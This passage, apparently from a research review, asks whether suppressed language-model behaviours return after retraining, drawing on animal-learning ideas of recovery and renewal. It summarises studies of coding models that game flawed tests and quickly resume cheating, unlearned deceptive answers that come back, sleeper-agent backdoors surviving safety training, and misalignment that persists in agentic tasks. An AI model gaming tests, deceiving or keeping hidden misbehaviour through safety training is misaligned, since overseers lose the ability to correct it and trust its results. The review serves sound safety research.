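Some of the lost skill also came back without retraining on it. Models that had unlearned the skill by one common method resumed ordinary chess training, which still did not cover replies to check. Within 12 steps, they scored between 0.81 and 0.91 out of 1 on the skill, while the scores of models never taught it changed by less than 0.03. If unrelated training corresponds to a delay, this resembles spontaneous recovery more than relearning.

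Savings can be small, and they can fade. The speech models in *Lost but not erased* relearned their first language only 14 percent faster than models that had never learned it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) measured how fast networks relearned rules that fine-tuning had stopped them from using. At first the networks relearned the rules much faster than new networks learned them, but this advantage disappeared after long enough fine-tuning. General knowledge should have given the older networks some advantage anyway, so the comparison with new networks exaggerates the early savings but makes their later loss more convincing.

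Suppression can even slow later learning. In *DETER* (2026), developers suppressed models' learning of medical material throughout initial training. These models later needed more than twice as much medical text to reach a normal level as either models whose training data left medicine out or models that had unlearned it after initial training. But this method prevents a model from learning the material, so it can't remove a bad habit that developers discover later.

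Retraining can restore unlearned material even when the retraining text doesn't cover it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that text with a similar sentence structure restores unlearned material better than text on the same topic. This fits the finding that a code-like format can bring back misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code.

Fewer studies concern conduct. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a model that had unlearned deceptive answers gave them only about 3 percent of the time after ten retraining examples, but nearly 90 percent after twenty-five. This counts as savings only if a similar model that never had the habit would need more examples to learn it.

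How well suppression resists retraining also depends on the method. He and colleagues compared several methods on their hint-following models. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the hints at first changed the answer on 70.3 percent of the questions it could otherwise get right. Training the model to copy good answers reduced this to 5.9 percent, and penalties reduced it to 6.6 percent. Penalties combined with practice at recovering from partly written bad answers reduced it to 2.0 percent. The model had followed 26.1 percent of the hints before anyone taught it to cheat, so all three methods did more than reverse that training. When the researchers trained the models to cheat again, suppression from the combined method usually lasted best. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, though, suppression from copying good answers lasted better under heavy retraining.

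Penalties alone failed on Qwen3-4B, which still followed 74.8 percent of the hints. After the model was trained to copy good answers, penalties reduced the rate to 1.3 percent. When nearly all of a model's answers are bad, their scores hardly differ, so penalties change little.

### Knowing how to cheat

Fast relearning of chess or medicine is weak evidence about goals. A model penalized for flattery can stop flattering without forgetting how, just as a rat that stops pressing a lever still knows how to press it. The model also needs that knowledge to recognize flattery or write a flattering character in a story. It might therefore relearn to flatter quickly just because it still knows how, even if no tendency to seek approval had survived.

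In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied a coding model whose conduct stopped reflecting what it had learned. They rewarded the model for passing a flawed set of tests, which it could also pass by cheating. After about 180 training steps, 40 percent of its solutions were cheats. They then rewarded it only for passing a complete set of tests, and cheating fell to 3 percent. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, cheating reached 25 percent within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

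During the honest period, the researchers showed the model examples of cheating and asked it about them. In about 73 percent of cases, it recognized that the solution was wrong, that the flawed tests would accept it, and why. This proportion had hardly changed since the switch to the complete tests.

That knowledge could explain the fast return even if no goal survived. The model still cheated occasionally, so the flawed tests soon rewarded it for cheating again. The figure of 164 steps also comes from the start of training. A fairer comparison would be a model that had spent the same 260 steps on honest tests and learned as much about the tasks.

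Beigi and colleagues also closed two of the three loopholes in the flawed tests. Within 60 steps, 85 to 91 percent of the cheating used the remaining loophole. A habit of using one particular loophole would not produce this shift, but the shift doesn't require a surviving goal either, because the remaining loophole still earned a reward.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a return that looks more like resurgence. Models that had moved from cheating to honest solutions went back to cheating when honest solutions earned too little. The tighter the limit on reward for correct answers, the sooner they went back. But these models could still earn reward by cheating, unlike rats whose first lever no longer delivers food.

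### A proxy, a penalty and a new setting

No published study appears to have taught a language model a proxy goal, penalized the model for acting on it, and then tested for the same conduct in new settings. Beigi et al. returned their model to the same kind of coding task, which tests for rapid reacquisition rather than renewal. He et al. penalized their models for following hints, but tested them with the same four kinds of hint.

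Researchers studying goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a proxy goal instead of the intended one, do test proxy goals in new settings, but they usually try to prevent these goals from forming. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, looks for training methods that stop agents in simple games from learning a proxy goal, rather than penalizing the goal after they learn it.

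Dubiński and colleagues also discuss "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. The misbehaviour could survive several kinds of safety training. However, the models had learned from the start to behave differently with and without the trigger, so a penalty did not cause their good behaviour when the trigger was absent.

The closest experiment, described by Dubiński and colleagues, is a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. In it, models learned to cheat for rewards and became more broadly misaligned. The researchers then gave them safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like requests. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the models carried out tasks as agents.

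Renewal predicts this pattern, which appeared here in a more realistic setting than the insecure-code experiments. The 70 percent is a share of the misalignment the models showed before safety training, so a pre-existing difference between chat and agent tasks can't explain it. Such a difference might explain the GPT-4o result. The safety training, however, rewarded good conduct in general and did not specifically penalize cheating, so this experiment doesn't show what penalizing the proxy itself would have done.
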